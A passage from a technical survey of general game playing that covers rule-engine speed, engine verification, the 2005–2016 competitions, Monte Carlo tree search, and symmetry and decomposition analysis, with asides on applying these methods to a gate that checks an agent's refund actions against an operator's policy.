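| Amazons | 5.7 | 2,316 | 28.1 | 30,519 | 596,240 | 402 s |

Without a cache, the network was between 94 and 855 times as fast as the Prover in 12 of the 13 games. In the other game, Amazons, it was only five times as fast. The Amazons network has nearly 600,000 components and took over six minutes to build, longer than the five minutes that some matches allow for preparation.

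These figures are for networks simplified by removing wires whose value never changes, wires that only pass a value along, and components whose output is not used. In Othello, this cut the network from 1.3 million components to about 207,000 and made it almost seven times as fast. The average speed gain over the 13 games was 73%, but Othello accounts for much of that.

A cache stores the answers to earlier questions, and it helped the Prover more than the network. In Skirmish, a simplified form of chess, the two engines with caches had nearly the same average speed, but the player with the network won every match. The Prover was about 340 times slower than the network in the opening and caught up only in the last few moves, when the match was already lost. In Amazons and Othello, the player with the Prover could not finish one simulation in its first ten seconds. A gate would have a similar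 problem if it were fast on average but slow in situations new to it.

Since a propositional network is a logic circuit, it can also run as hardware. Siwek, Kowalski and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Propositional Networks on FPGA*, loaded networks for six games onto a reconfigurable chip. Connect Four reached 7 million states per second, compared with about 286,000 for the same kind of network in software and 561 for the Prover. Reversi went from 4,806 to about 1.2 million. But preparing the chip took from over 4 minutes to 14 minutes per game, and a person had to start the process on another computer. Breakthrough alone also took up 72% of the chip's limited space.

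Communication between the circuit and the search program reduced the benefit further. The search program ran on an ordinary processor next to the circuit, and requesting one simulation at a time was very inefficient, so Siwek and colleagues batched the requests. The hardware player then ran far more simulations than the software player but could not build as large a search tree. Such hardware would help little with a gate that has to check one call and then wait for the next.

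### Compilation and faster languages

A compiler translates the rules into a program in an ordinary language such as C++, and then into machine code. Compiling GDL does not by itself change how the engine reasons. The compiled engines described in *GGP with Advanced Reasoning and Board Knowledge Discovery* still work backwards from a question, as Prolog does. The largest speed gains have come from combining compilation with languages that are closer to how an ordinary program works.

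Regular Boardgames (RBG) describes a game with a regular expression, a pattern that specifies which sequences of steps on a board make up a valid play. According to *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing*, RBG can handle games with complex rules and many possible moves, such as Go and Arimaa, that are impractical in GDL. Ludii, a system built to model traditional games from throughout history, instead uses a language with a few thousand keywords for common game concepts. Its developers could optimise the code behind each keyword.

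*Regular Games* (Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest of these languages, also called Regular Games, as a successor to RBG. A game description consists of variables, such as the contents of the board, and a graph. Each edge of the graph carries a simple instruction, such as comparing two values or assigning a new one, and some edges also carry a label. To find the legal moves, the engine follows every path on which all the comparisons hold until it reaches a point where control passes to someone else. The labels along a path make up the move.

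The compiler turns each node of the graph into a C++ function, each comparison into an `if` and each choice among values into a loop. For tic-tac-toe, the result does roughly the work of these three lines:

```
for (int square = 0; square < 9; ++square)
    if (board[square] == BLANK)
        moves.push_back(square);
```

The code does not need to check whose turn it is, because each player's turn has its own place in the graph.

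Miernik and colleagues measured how many playouts (complete random games) ran per second on a Ryzen 9 3950X processor. They tested 37 games and variants, averaging three one-minute runs for each.

| Game | Regular Games | RBG | Ludii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 1,297,176 | 914,514 | 55,858 |
| Breakthrough | 82,135 | 50,977 | 3,365 |
| Reversi | 28,445 | 19,838 | 1,497 |
| Gomoku | 26,126 | 22,458 | 19,603 |
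| Chess | 1,572 | 995 | 113 |
| Backgammon | 2,323 | – | 7 |

Regular Games was faster than the other two systems, RBG and Ludii, in every game that the team had written for it. It was typically 10 to 20 times as fast as Ludii, but only a third faster in Gomoku. RBG has no figure for backgammon because it cannot express dice.

The speed comes at a cost, and each language gives up something different:

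- **RBG** cannot express hidden information or chance. It assumes that a game has a single board, and complex games such as chess have long descriptions that take a long time to compile.
- **Ludii** gives up a small language. Its descriptions are short, but they run only in Ludii's own software, and another group would have to reproduce thousands of keywords to build a compatible engine.
- **Regular Games** gives up some safety. To save time, the engine need not check that each instruction is valid, so the author has to guarantee it, and an invalid instruction has no defined meaning. The language is also verbose, and people normally write in a friendlier one that the system translates.

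A faster language can still be slow in the worst case. Miernik and colleagues proved that deciding whether the first player has any legal move is EXPSPACE-complete in Regular Games, or PSPACE-complete if variables cannot nest too deeply. In GDL, listing the legal moves in one state takes polynomial time if the number of variables is bounded. A single move in Regular Games can require a long computation that a GDL description would have to spread over many states.

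Translating existing rules into the new language works only partly. Translation and optimisation exceeded a 60-second limit on five of 80 RBG descriptions, including all three versions of Arimaa. A translator from GDL is still experimental and grounds the rules first, which Miernik and colleagues consider infeasible for the most complex games. They report times for only three small games: 0.05 seconds for the Monty Hall problem, 0.24 for tic-tac-toe and about two for Connect Four.

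### Checking that engines agree

Before their speed tests, Sironi and Winands checked whether each version of the network gave the same results as the Prover on about 300 games. They ran both engines through the same random simulations for 60 seconds per game and compared the legal moves, next states, endings and final scores. The program could not build networks for 12 of the games in time, but every version agreed with the Prover on all the others.

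This is strong evidence for small games but weaker for large ones. The Prover processes 5.7 Amazons states per second, so it covers only about 340 in a minute. A fault that appears only in rare positions could easily go unnoticed.

*CoToan* (2026) uses a proof instead, for a board game based on arithmetic that exists both as a GDL description and as a Python program. Write Φ(S) for the GDL facts that correspond to a Python state S. The claim is that the legal moves in S and Φ(S) match one to one, and that for every legal move *a* of player *p*:

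Φ(T<sub>P</sub>(S, a)) = T<sub>G</sub>(Φ(S), J<sub>p</sub>(a))

T<sub>P</sub> computes the next state in Python, and T<sub>G</sub> computes it in GDL. J<sub>p</sub>(a) pairs the move with a `noop` for the other player. Under the equation, moving and then translating gives the same result as translating and then moving. If the starting states also correspond, the two versions agree throughout any match.

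Both methods compare one formal version of the rules with another, so they cannot detect a mistake that appears in both versions. The faulty description of Othello at the 2006 competition would have passed Sironi and Winands's test, since the network and the Prover would have used the same wrong rule. When two systems' rules are written separately, differences between them can reveal such mistakes. While aligning their games with Ludii's, Miernik and colleagues found that Ludii's backgammon sometimes ended a move too early and that its version of the Mill Game failed to recognise a mill when a player had three pieces left.

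Optimisation can also introduce errors. The Regular Games system checks the description after every transformation, for instance that types match and the graph is still connected, but these checks do not prove that the legal moves are unchanged. Miernik and colleagues label one of their optimisations, which moves shared conditions to an earlier point in the graph, as unsafe because it can change the rules. An operator compiling a refund policy should leave such an optimisation switched off.

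### What speed figures cannot show

Figures from different studies are hard to compare. Sironi and Winands counted states, while Miernik and colleagues counted complete games. A game of Connect Four lasts at least seven moves, so 1.3 million playouts per second means at least nine million moves per second, about 74 times the speed of the propositional network without its cache. But Miernik and colleagues also used a much newer processor, and the two tests had no engine in common, so nobody can tell from these numbers how much of the difference is due to the language.

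On the same computer, small changes to the rules can greatly affect speed. Chess in Regular Games runs at 1,572 playouts per second under the normal rules and at 13,170 if players win by capturing the king, because the engine no longer has to test whether a move leaves the king in check. Alquerque, an ancestor of draughts, ran almost five times as fast under RBG's rules as under Ludii's, though the paired variants differ mainly in their limits on the number of turns. *A note on the recent empirical evaluation of RBG and Ludii* (2019) disputed such details, arguing that a published comparison of the two systems had significant flaws that skewed its results.

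An engine's measured speed depends partly on how the rules are written. Regular Games ran the board game Pentago at 43,875 playouts per second when Miernik and colleagues wrote the rules directly for it, but at 500 when they translated the rules automatically from the RBG description.

None of these figures shows whether the rules express what their author meant, and they are of little use for working out what a gate needs. A player has to list all its legal moves in thousands of states per second, but a gate has to judge one call that the agent has already written out. The refund desk's rule for `refund` has three variables, for the order, the customer and the payment method. In a shop the size of the one in τ²-bench, with 1,000 orders and 500 customers, and two payment methods, this rule has a million grounded versions. Reachability analysis would cut them to 1,000, because each order belongs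 to one customer, who paid for it in one way. But if the agent proposes `refund(o1, giftcard)`, the call already gives the order and the method. Without any grounding, the gate can use three lookups to find that Ana paid for the order and check that she has authenticated and that she confirmed the gift card.

Proof on demand also works better for a shop that takes new orders all day, because it reads the current records, whereas a grounded network contains only the orders that existed when the operator built it. Amounts of money are also hard to ground. GDL has no arithmetic, so game authors often list the sums and comparisons they need as facts. A table of 90 pairs of numbers is enough for *CoToan*, but a rule that no refund may exceed the price of the order would have to cover about ten billion pairs for prices up to $1,000 in steps of one cent. Ordinary code compares any two of these amounts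 in a single step.

A fast engine could still be useful before the agent goes into service. An operator can simulate conversations against the encoded policy and look for states in which the agent cannot help a customer. An hour of simulation covers about 11,500 states at the Prover's speed on Othello and 2.3 million at the speed of the network without a cache.

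## What the competitions from 2005 to 2016 showed

Engine speed mattered most to people who wanted their programs to win matches. The main venue for these matches was the International General Game Playing Competition. A Stanford University group led by Michael Genesereth organised it every year from 2005 to 2016, usually alongside a large AI conference.

### How the competition worked

Nine teams entered the first competition. *Automatic Heuristic Construction in a Complete General Game Player* (Kuhlmann, Dresner and Stone, 2006) describes it from an entrant's perspective. The organisers grouped the programs for two- and three-player games, including Nothello, a variant of Othello. The final round was a race in which all players moved at the same time. The programs received no information identifying their opponents, and the organisers scrambled the words in the rules.

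Later events had two stages. In the preliminaries, each program played a mixture of puzzles and games and collected points under the `goal` rules. The best players then met in a knockout stage of two-player games, where a match usually consisted of three different games. The number of finalists varied. Genesereth and Björnsson give it as eight, but there were twelve in 2014 and four in 2010, according to the 2010 notice from AAAI (2010), the association whose conference hosted the event. By 2012, a player had to lose two matches to be eliminated.

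Adding up points changed what counted as good play. Steve Draper and Andrew Rose, who wrote Sancho, the 2014 winner, give two examples in *Sancho is GGP Champion 2014!* (2014). In Alquerque each capture earned ten points, so losing by 90 to 100 was better than winning by 10 to 0. In Chinook, which is two simultaneous games of draughts, each player scored on only one of the boards but was allowed to pass. Sancho never moved on the board where its opponent could score, and the opponent finished with nothing. Draper and Rose thought this made Chinook a poor game.

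### The winners

| Year | Winner | Developers | How it chose moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | ClunePlayer | Jim Clune | Weighted heuristics |
| 2006 | FluxPlayer | Stephan Schiffel, Michael Thielscher | Heuristics |
| 2007, 2008 | CadiaPlayer | Yngvi Björnsson, Hilmar Finnsson | MCTS |
| 2009, 2010 | Ary | Jean Méhat, Tristan Cazenave | MCTS |
| 2011 | TurboTurtle | Sam Schreiber | Probably MCTS |
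| 2012 | CadiaPlayer | Yngvi Björnsson, Hilmar Finnsson | MCTS |
| 2013 | TurboTurtle | Sam Schreiber | Probably MCTS |
| 2014 | Sancho | Steve Draper, Andrew Rose | MCTS with a propositional network |
| 2015 | Galvanise | Richard Emslie | Probably MCTS |
| 2016 | WoodStock | Frédéric Koriche, Sylvain Lagrue, Éric Piette, Sébastien Tabary | Constraint solving |

The published lists name the same winning programs but sometimes credit different people. The University of New South Wales credits Ary to Méhat and Cazenave, while Genesereth and Björnsson name only Méhat. Wikipedia's list of winners adds Gylfi Þór Guðmundsson to the CadiaPlayer team of 2008 and is also the source for Galvanise's win. The entries marked "probably" are based on Genesereth and Björnsson's remark in 2013 that almost every player used some version of MCTS.

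The first two winners relied on heuristics, rules of thumb for judging an unfinished position. A common one was to prefer positions that leave the opponent few legal moves. ClunePlayer used its preparation time to play practice games and work out how much weight to give each heuristic.

ClunePlayer won the 2005 competition but lost the final to FluxPlayer a year later. The game was a variant of checkers with forced captures, and ClunePlayer gave heavy weight to limiting its opponent's moves. The best way it found to do this was to sacrifice its own pieces, because an opponent who has to capture has few moves to choose from. ClunePlayer usually could not capture anything in return.

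### Monte Carlo tree search step by step

CadiaPlayer entered in 2007 with a different method. Instead of judging unfinished positions, it simulated games to the end and averaged the results. Finnsson (2012), in *Simulation-Based General Game Playing*, describes the procedure. The program keeps a tree of the positions it has examined, starting from the current one, and repeats four steps until its time runs out:

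1. **Selection.** Follow the tree downwards, choosing a move at each position with the formula below.
2. **Playout.** On leaving the tree, play moves at random, or with a slight bias towards promising ones, until the game ends.
3. **Expansion.** Add the first new position of this simulation to the tree.
4. **Back-propagation.** Use the final score to update the average of every move chosen inside the tree.

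The program then plays the move with the highest average. The selection formula goes by the name of UCT, short for Upper Confidence Bounds applied to Trees:

a* = argmax<sub>a ∈ A(s)</sub> [ Q(s, a) + C √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ) ]

A(s) is the set of legal moves in state s, and Q(s, a) is the average score after move a. N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried the move there, and C is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the program has rarely tried. It shrinks each time the program picks the move and grows slowly while the program picks others. The program picks any move it has not yet tried before it repeats one.

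Suppose a player has visited a state 100 times and C is 40:

| Move | Average score Q | Trials N | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 60 | 11.1 | 71.1 |
| Second | 55 | 25 | 17.2 | **72.2** |
| Third | 40 | 15 | 22.2 | 62.2 |

The program tries the second move, although the first has a better average. If that simulation ends in a loss (0), the second move's average falls to 52.9 and its sum to 69.7, so the next simulation tries the first move. If it ends in a win (100), the sum rises to 73.6 and the program tries the second move again.

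MINI-Player's developers, whose program was a Polish entrant, published figures from a game of Connect Four on a board with eight columns. In seven seconds, the search ran about 48,000 simulations for the first move. It tried the fourth column in 12,829 of them, with an average score of 61.7, and the first column in only 2,319, with an average of 50. A constant of 300 fits these figures, because each column's average score plus its bonus then comes to between 70.4 and 70.5. The search had spread its simulations until the bonuses almost exactly made up for the differences in average score.

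MCTS uses the legal moves and the next state for selection and playout, and the final score for back-propagation. A GDL description provides all of these, so the programmer needn't know anything about good play. Świechowski, Park and colleagues (2015), in *Recent Advances in General Game Playing*, consider this the main reason for the method's success in the field. They add that the search can stop at any time and still return a move, which is useful when each move has a time limit. Somebody would have to add scores to an operator's policy before an agent could use MCTS on it.

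UCT provably converges on the best move given enough simulations, but a player has only seconds to choose. Finnsson calls CadiaPlayer "hopeless" in many chess-like games compared with programs that used traditional search. One cause is what he calls optimistic moves, which look strong unless the opponent finds the right reply. If only one of 30 legal moves is the right reply, random play misses it 29 times out of 30, so it takes many simulations to show that the optimistic move is bad.

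### Faster simulations and more analysis

Once nearly everyone used MCTS, entrants looked for ways to run more simulations or learn more from each one. In *A Parallel General Game Player*, Méhat and Cazenave ran Ary on a cluster of computers. This worked very well for checkers and fairly well for other two-player games with alternating moves, but it did not help in a few games.

Sancho ran its simulations on a propositional network. In the 2014 preliminaries, it played the board game Hex against the program General, its closest rival at the time. Sancho ran about 70,000 simulations per turn, compared with only a couple of thousand for General, and won fairly easily. It finished the preliminaries first, with 1,612 of a possible 1,887 points.

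Analysis of the rules also began to help programs win. Genesereth and Björnsson wrote in 2013 that no competitor had yet made effective use of methods for splitting a game into independent parts. The last game of the 2014 final was Joint Connect Four, which consists of two games of Connect Four played at once, and Sancho won it by searching each board separately.

WoodStock, the 2016 winner, instead used constraint solving, in which a program looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions together. CRIL's *Woodstock wins the General Game Playing international competition* (2016) reports that the program came out of Éric Piette's doctoral research at a laboratory in northern France. One win is not enough evidence to tell whether this approach was better than MCTS with a propositional network.

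### Illegal moves, timeouts and broken players

The game manager replaced illegal and late moves with random legal ones, so a fault could make a player lose a match without stopping play, and the score did not show what had gone wrong. Neither Genesereth and Björnsson's history of the competition nor Finnsson's table of results includes counts of illegal moves or timeouts, so neither rate can be calculated from the competition record.

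An MCTS player chooses from the legal moves its own engine computes, so it should make an illegal move only if the engine is faulty or the player has lost track of the state. Draper's posts on Sancho describe how such faults arise. The day before the first qualifying round in 2014, Sancho failed both small games that the organisers used as an entry test.

In the first failure, Sancho had no time for its analysis. The test allowed five seconds of preparation, but Sancho always reserved at least five seconds for network delays. Without the analysis, it could not play even a trivial game. Draper changed the program so that it always took at least one second.

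In the second game, Sancho found no legal moves. The game was a 19-line puzzle that ended after two steps with a score of 0, whatever the player did. To save time in puzzles, Sancho removed every part of the network that could not affect the score. Nothing in this game could affect the score, so the optimisation removed the whole game, including the rules for legal moves. A compiled policy has to keep its rules about permitted actions even if they make no difference to any measure of success.

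Another optimisation, meant to remove moves that are never legal, had already caused trouble that week. It broke the check for the end of the game in Sheep & Wolf, so the game never finished. When Draper took the optimisation out, Sancho's analysis of Sudoku stopped working, and it solved the puzzle about as well as a player that moved at random. Two tiny test games had exposed serious faults in Sancho, which was otherwise among the strongest programs in the field and won the championship four weeks later.

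Other entrants had similar problems. MINI-Player came seventh in 2012 but 11th in 2013, when it had trouble with single-player games and missed the final day.

### Matches against people

The organisers also held demonstration matches between a program and a human, called Carbon versus Silicon. IEEE Spectrum reported that programs still struggled against people in the first of these, in 2005, but that no human had won since. In 2012 CadiaPlayer beat Chris Welty.

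Sancho beat a conference attendee 2–0 in January 2015. Draper, who posted *Local Search in Breakthrough-like games* that year, admitted that Sancho should have lost the first game. The game was Breakthrough, a race to get a pawn across the board, and the opponent missed a fairly short forced win.

These matches are weak evidence about how programs compare with skilled people, because they were short and at least some of the opponents were conference visitors rather than experts at the game. They do show that by about 2012 a program could beat an intelligent adult at a game whose rules it had just received.

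### How much the results prove

Genesereth and Björnsson had no doubt that the players of 2013 could easily beat those of the early years, and they credited MCTS with the largest improvement. The change in 2007 is convincing because nearly all the other teams adopted MCTS afterwards. The results are much weaker evidence of which of two MCTS players was better in a given year.

The main reason is the small number of games. MINI-Player's developers write that two programs typically met only two to four times in a day. A program that wins 60% of its games against an opponent will lose a best-of-three match about 35% of the time. The developers played 250 matches of each game in their own experiments, and the margin of error was still about five points on a 0-to-100 scale. With four matches it would be more than 40 points. In 2009 CadiaPlayer came first in the preliminaries but finished outside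 the top three in the finals. In 2014 the defending champion, TurboTurtle, lost in its first round.

Results also depended on the choice of games. MINI-Player's developers tested it against the 2012 version of CadiaPlayer in 17 games. It averaged 55.6 points, where 50 would mean the two were equal, but its results ranged from 26.6 in Pentago to 83.4 in Farming Quandaries. A playoff match had only three games, so the organisers could have unintentionally decided the winner by choosing them. They also chose games to highlight particular research problems, and by 2013 they had begun to favour games that a player could split into parts.

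The games were also not always new to the programmers, who could therefore tune their programs to familiar kinds of game. In the players' forum thread *Past competitions*, alandau (2013) told Rose that most of the Stanford games used in earlier tournaments were in two public collections. Draper and Rose spent the last days before the 2014 event testing Sancho on games from those collections. They singled out Duidoku, a two-player version of Sudoku, as a game in the preliminaries that they had not seen before.

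A win could reflect good software engineering as much as a good idea. Alandau thought hobbyists had done better on average than academic groups, perhaps because many were professional software developers. Draper came to the field through a free online course, and Emslie won a later run of the course before winning the championship with Galvanise. The course also helped raise the number of entrants from 10–15 in earlier years to 49 in 2014.

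The competition's largest limitation as a guide for agents under operator rules is that it rewarded strong play and did not measure how exactly players followed the rules. Draper argued in 2015 that a player need not play exactly the game it receives. If the scoring rules of a game such as Reversi were slow to evaluate, Sancho could test a simpler guess in random games, such as that the player with more pieces wins, and then use it in place of the rules. A player using such an approximation can often beat one that follows the rules exactly but searches more slowly. Sancho approximated the rules for scoring and for ending the game, but not the rules for legal moves.

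### The end of the series

The list of champions stops in 2016, and the organisers apparently gave no public explanation. In 2013, Genesereth and Björnsson had written that the field's biggest problem might be its name, which made the work sound frivolous. They had considered "General Problem Solving" for the competition, but the existing name was too well established.

They also concluded that choosing good moves was the hard part of general game playing, because powerful programs already existed for working out what GDL rules imply. If someone has already turned the operator's prose into formal rules, a gate has only the easier job of working out what those rules imply.

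## Experiments on using structure found in the rules

A player that relies solely on Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses the rules only to compute legal moves, next states and final scores. Schiffel (2011), in *Knowledge-Based General Game Playing*, calls this the knowledge-free approach. A player can also analyse the rules for structure, such as symmetries, independent subgames and measures of progress towards the goal, and use it to guide or shorten the search.

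Some of these analyses produce proven results, and others produce guesses that may be wrong. If a player misjudges how promising a position is, it plays worse, but a deeper search can still correct the mistake. Wrongly treating two positions as equivalent can do more harm, because the player examines only one of them and more search won't reveal the error.

### Scoring how nearly the goal holds

FluxPlayer, the 2006 champion, builds its judgement of a position from the `goal` rules. Schiffel and Thielscher (2007), in *Fluxplayer*, explain the method with a puzzle about three blocks, which has this goal:

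```
on(a, b) & on(b, c) & ontable(c)
```

In ordinary logic the goal is false until all three conditions hold, so a player cannot tell a position that meets two of them from one that meets none. FluxPlayer uses fuzzy logic instead, in which truth is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a true condition counts as 0.9, a false one counts as 0.1, and "and" means multiplication:

| Conditions that hold | Score |
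|---|---|
| None | 0.001 |
| One | 0.009 |
| Two | 0.081 |
| All three | 0.729 |

Multiplying the scores of a goal's conditions fails when the goal is long. If each true condition scores 0.9, seven of them score 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 0.48, which is on the "false" side of 0.5 even though every condition is true. Schiffel and Thielscher therefore added a rule that when two parts both score above 0.5, their combination cannot score below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, seven true conditions score 0.9, the same as three.

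The floor makes the score depend on the order of the conditions in the formula, even though that order has no meaning in GDL. In a position that meets two of the three conditions, if the false condition comes last, the two true ones first combine to 0.9, and the total is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the false condition comes first, the total is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. FluxPlayer uses a different formula instead of multiplication, and a suitable choice keeps this effect small but does not remove it.

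The heuristic only estimates progress. In *Knowledge-Based General Game Playing*, Haufe, Michulke and colleagues acknowledge that its main assumption, that a player can change each fact independently of the others, is not true in general. In the blocks example, if `a` is on `b` and both `b` and `c` are on the table, two conditions hold, but the solution needs three moves because the player has to take `a` off `b` first. If all three blocks are on the table, only one condition holds, but the solution needs two moves. The heuristic therefore gives the first position a higher score even though it is further from the goal.

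At the refund desk, the same scoring would give a higher score to a refund that lacks only the customer's "yes" than to one that also lacks authentication. That might help an agent choose its next question, but a gate has to block both refunds.

### Counters, boards and pieces

Many goals involve a quantity or a place on a board, where a condition can be nearly true. To measure how nearly, a player first has to recognise the numbers and boards, since their names mean nothing to it. A step counter looks like this:

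```
plus_one(0, 1)
plus_one(1, 2)
plus_one(2, 3)
init(moves_made(0))
next(moves_made(New)) <= true(moves_made(Old)) & plus_one(Old, New)
```

Kuhlmann, Dresner and Stone built a player that searched the text of the rules for patterns such as orderings and boards. A relation like `plus_one` puts objects in order. A fact like `cell(Row, Col, Mark)` describes a board if the first two arguments determine the third, which then names the piece on the square. For each feature it found, the player made two candidate heuristics, one to increase the feature's value and one to decrease it, and different computers searched with different candidates. Because the player did not consult the `goal` rules, it had no good way to tell which candidate led towards a win.

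FluxPlayer accepts a relation as a successor relation if no object has two successors or two predecessors and no two different objects succeed each other. The number of objects is finite, so the program can prove this by checking every object. The test depends on what the relation does, not on how its rules are written, so rewriting the rules in an equivalent form does not change the result.

Identifying boards is less certain, because it depends on which states a match can reach. Haufe and colleagues write that the players built by Kuhlmann's team and described by Clune (2007) in *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing* tested such properties in random sample matches and then relied on an "informed guess". FluxPlayer's developers later replaced this guess with induction proofs where the prover could find them.

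Once FluxPlayer has found an order, it can score how close a false condition is to being true. Suppose a goal requires more coins than the player has, on a scale with 20 values. With a threshold of 0.9, the false condition scores 0.1 × (1 − gap/20), so a player who is two coins short gets 0.09 and one who is ten short gets 0.05. For pieces on a board, FluxPlayer uses the number of steps along rows and columns to the target square, averaged over all matching pieces.

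Schiffel and Thielscher evaluated these features using more than 400 matches from the 2006 competition. FluxPlayer scored above its average in games whose goal was a list of concrete facts and in games that gave points for partial success. It beat its opponents by a wide margin when the goal involved a quantity. Its scores were only average, and its lead was smaller, when the goal involved distances on a board.

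FluxPlayer did poorly when the goal gave no useful information about the position, for example when each condition in the goal was equally true or false in all the positions the search was comparing. These results are consistent with the heuristic helping when the goal is informative. They are not a controlled test, because nobody ran FluxPlayer with individual features removed, and many games had several of the properties at once.

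### Symmetry from a graph of the rules

In tic-tac-toe, the four corners are equivalent opening moves, and so are the four edges. A player that knows this has to examine only three openings instead of nine. *Symmetry Detection in General Game Playing* (Schiffel, 2010) finds such symmetries from the rules alone.

His program turns the rules into a graph. Every symbol, argument position, condition and rule becomes a vertex, and edges connect the parts that belong together. Labels mark each vertex's kind, so a constant can swap only with another constant, and keywords such as `legal` stay fixed. A standard graph tool then looks for ways to swap vertices that leave the graph unchanged. Each one corresponds to a way of renaming the game's symbols that leaves the rules unchanged.

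Schiffel's tic-tac-toe labels one side of the board `a`, `b`, `c` and the other 1, 2, 3. Swapping `a` and `c` throughout gives the same set of rules, so the mirror image of any position plays the same way. Swapping 1 and 3 reflects the board in the other direction. Rotating the board by 90 degrees also requires swapping the two arguments of `cell` and `mark`, which an earlier kind of rule graph did not allow. Together these swaps give all eight symmetries of a square.

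Schiffel proved that every renaming the program finds is a true symmetry, meaning that legal moves, next states, endings and scores all correspond. During the search, the player keeps a table of positions it has already evaluated. Before it expands a new position, it checks the table for that position and every position symmetric to it, and reuses any value it finds.

In a complete search of tic-tac-toe, using symmetries avoided about seven eighths of the states. Most of the games in Schiffel's test also ran faster, but a few ran slower. The slowdown was largest in a game made of two copies of the puzzle Asteroids, which has so many symmetries that checking them took more time than it saved. Across 13 games, computing the symmetric versions of a state took between 0.02 and 3 times as long as expanding the state.

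Schiffel's player therefore keeps an estimate of the time saved. Suppose expanding a state takes 1 millisecond and checking its symmetries takes half a millisecond. If the player has expanded 10,000 states and avoided expanding another 4,000, the checks have taken five seconds and saved four. Once the loss passes a set limit, the player goes back to ordinary search.

#### Symmetries that vanish when the rules change form

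The proof guarantees that the symmetries are real, but not that the program finds them all. Schiffel gives the example of adding this line to tic-tac-toe:

```
p(a) <= distinct(a, a)
```

The condition is never true, so the line does nothing. But it contains `a` and not `c`, so swapping them no longer produces the same text, and the program doesn't detect the reflection. Writing `f(a)` in place of `a` hides the reflection too. The tic-tac-toe listing near the start of the report has a similar weakness because it uses 1, 2 and 3 for both rows and columns. A renaming that reverses the rows also reverses the columns, so only four of the eight symmetries remain visible.

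In *Constraint-Based Symmetry Detection in General Game Playing*, Koriche, Lagrue and colleagues tried to find symmetries that don't depend on how the rules are worded. Their program, WoodStock, grounds the rules, translates each turn into a constraint problem with variables for the facts and moves, and then looks for symmetries among the combinations that the constraints forbid. It can also treat positions as equivalent if they have the same value under best play to a limited depth, but this can be wrong because the value is partly estimated from random games.

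The experiments covered 66,000 matches in 25 games, with 180 seconds of preparation and 15 seconds per move. In every game, the program with symmetry detection won more than half its matches against the same program without it, from 53.1% in Pentago to 94.9% in Tic-Tac-Chess.

They also gave symmetries from a rule graph to two other search programs, with mixed results. One was GRAVE, a variant of MCTS. Symmetries helped GRAVE in Pentago, where WoodStock's method won 72.1% of its matches against plain GRAVE but only 58.4% when GRAVE used symmetries. In chess they made GRAVE weaker, and the method's win rate rose from 88.1% to 95.4%. GRAVE did worse with symmetries in 14 of the 20 games without chance, probably because processing them took a quarter of its computing time.

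#### What a wrong symmetry would do

Symmetries could also shorten the testing of operator rules. At the refund desk, swapping `ana` and `ben`, along with their email addresses, changes no rule except the record of who placed the order. A test of Ana's refund therefore covers the same refund for Ben, which saves a lot of repetition in a shop with 500 customers.

Gift cards and credit cards are also interchangeable in that listing, but only because it omits the exception for a gift card that the customer already holds. If an operator restored the exception but kept testing only credit cards, the tests would never cover it.

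### Splitting a game into independent parts

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one heap. With heaps of 1, 2, 3 and 5 objects, the first heap can have two sizes (one or none), the second three, the third four and the last six. That makes 2 × 3 × 4 × 6 = 144 combinations, not counting whose turn it is. A player that studies each heap separately has only 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 15 cases to consider. Another heap of five would multiply the number of combinations by six, to 864, but add only six separate cases, for a total of 21.

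Haufe and colleagues describe how FluxPlayer finds separate subgames within a game, using work by Günther, Schiffel and Thielscher that Zhao extended to games with several players. The program builds a graph that connects each move to the facts it requires and the facts it may change. Groups with no connection between them are separate subgames. Nim splits into six: the four heaps, the fact that records whose turn it is, and the move `noop`. The program has to ignore the turn as a condition for moving, because every move depends on it and this would connect all the heaps.

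The effects of a move can be hard to find because the rules may leave them implicit. When a player takes objects from heap `a`, the old size disappears only because no `next` rule carries it forward. FluxPlayer's method therefore assumes an effect unless it can rule one out. An unnecessary connection may hide a possible split, which wastes time but does no other harm.

The player must then combine what it has learned about the parts. In Nim, the best move depends on all the heaps together. The classic solution is to write the heap sizes in binary, here 001, 010, 011 and 101, and count the ones in each column. As long as a heap of at least two objects will remain, the winning move makes every count even, here by taking the whole heap of five. For games without such a formula, FluxPlayer searches each part, discards sequences of moves that make no difference to the overall goal, and searches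 for a good way to interleave the rest.

#### Gains and losses in search time

A standard test is Incredible, a single-player game that combines a maze, a blocks puzzle, a step counter and some moves that achieve nothing. Leaving the maze ends the game, so a player who leaves too early misses the points for the blocks.

*Exploiting Game Decompositions in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Hufschmitt, Vittaut and Jouandeau, 2019) reports that FluxPlayer needed about two hours and 41 million states to solve the game Incredible as a single game. Günther's team reduced this to 45 seconds and 3,212 states by splitting the game into subgames. The gain was much smaller for a solver that was already fast. In *A Systematic Solution to the (De-)Composition Problem in General Game Playing*, Cerexhe, Rajaratnam and colleagues used answer-set programming, and splitting cut their time from 6.11 seconds to 1.94.

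Hufschmitt and colleagues themselves adapted MCTS to build one search tree for each part. They compared it with ordinary MCTS on puzzles, including nonograms, in which the player colours squares to match numbers beside the rows and columns. Each figure is an average over the successful runs out of ten:

| Puzzle | Simulations, whole | Simulations, split | Time, whole | Time, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
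| Incredible | 280,158 | 13,199 | 74 s | 33 s |
| Eight queens | 67 | 22 | 0.01 s | 1.3 s |
| Nonogram "tetris" | 4,969,111 | 3,767 | 7 min 20 s | 16 s |
| Nonogram "cube" | 21,438,731 | 358,608 | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 53 min |

Splitting always reduced the number of simulations, but each one took longer. The eight queens puzzle was so easy that finding the split took more than a hundred times as long as solving the puzzle without it. In "cube", ordinary search failed in eight of ten runs, after about three hours each. Its average time is shorter than that of search with splitting only because the average excludes those failures. The experiments covered only single-player games.

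#### When the split is a guess

FluxPlayer's method depends partly on how the author wrote the rules. Hufschmitt, Vittaut and Méhat (2016), in *A General Approach of Game Description Decomposition for General Game Playing*, show how easily a rewrite can defeat such detectors. When a single move acts on two boards at once, Zhao's method works out which part of the move affects which board by comparing arguments:

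```
next(cell1(X1, Y1, o)) <= does(oplayer, mark(X1, Y1, X2, Y2))
```

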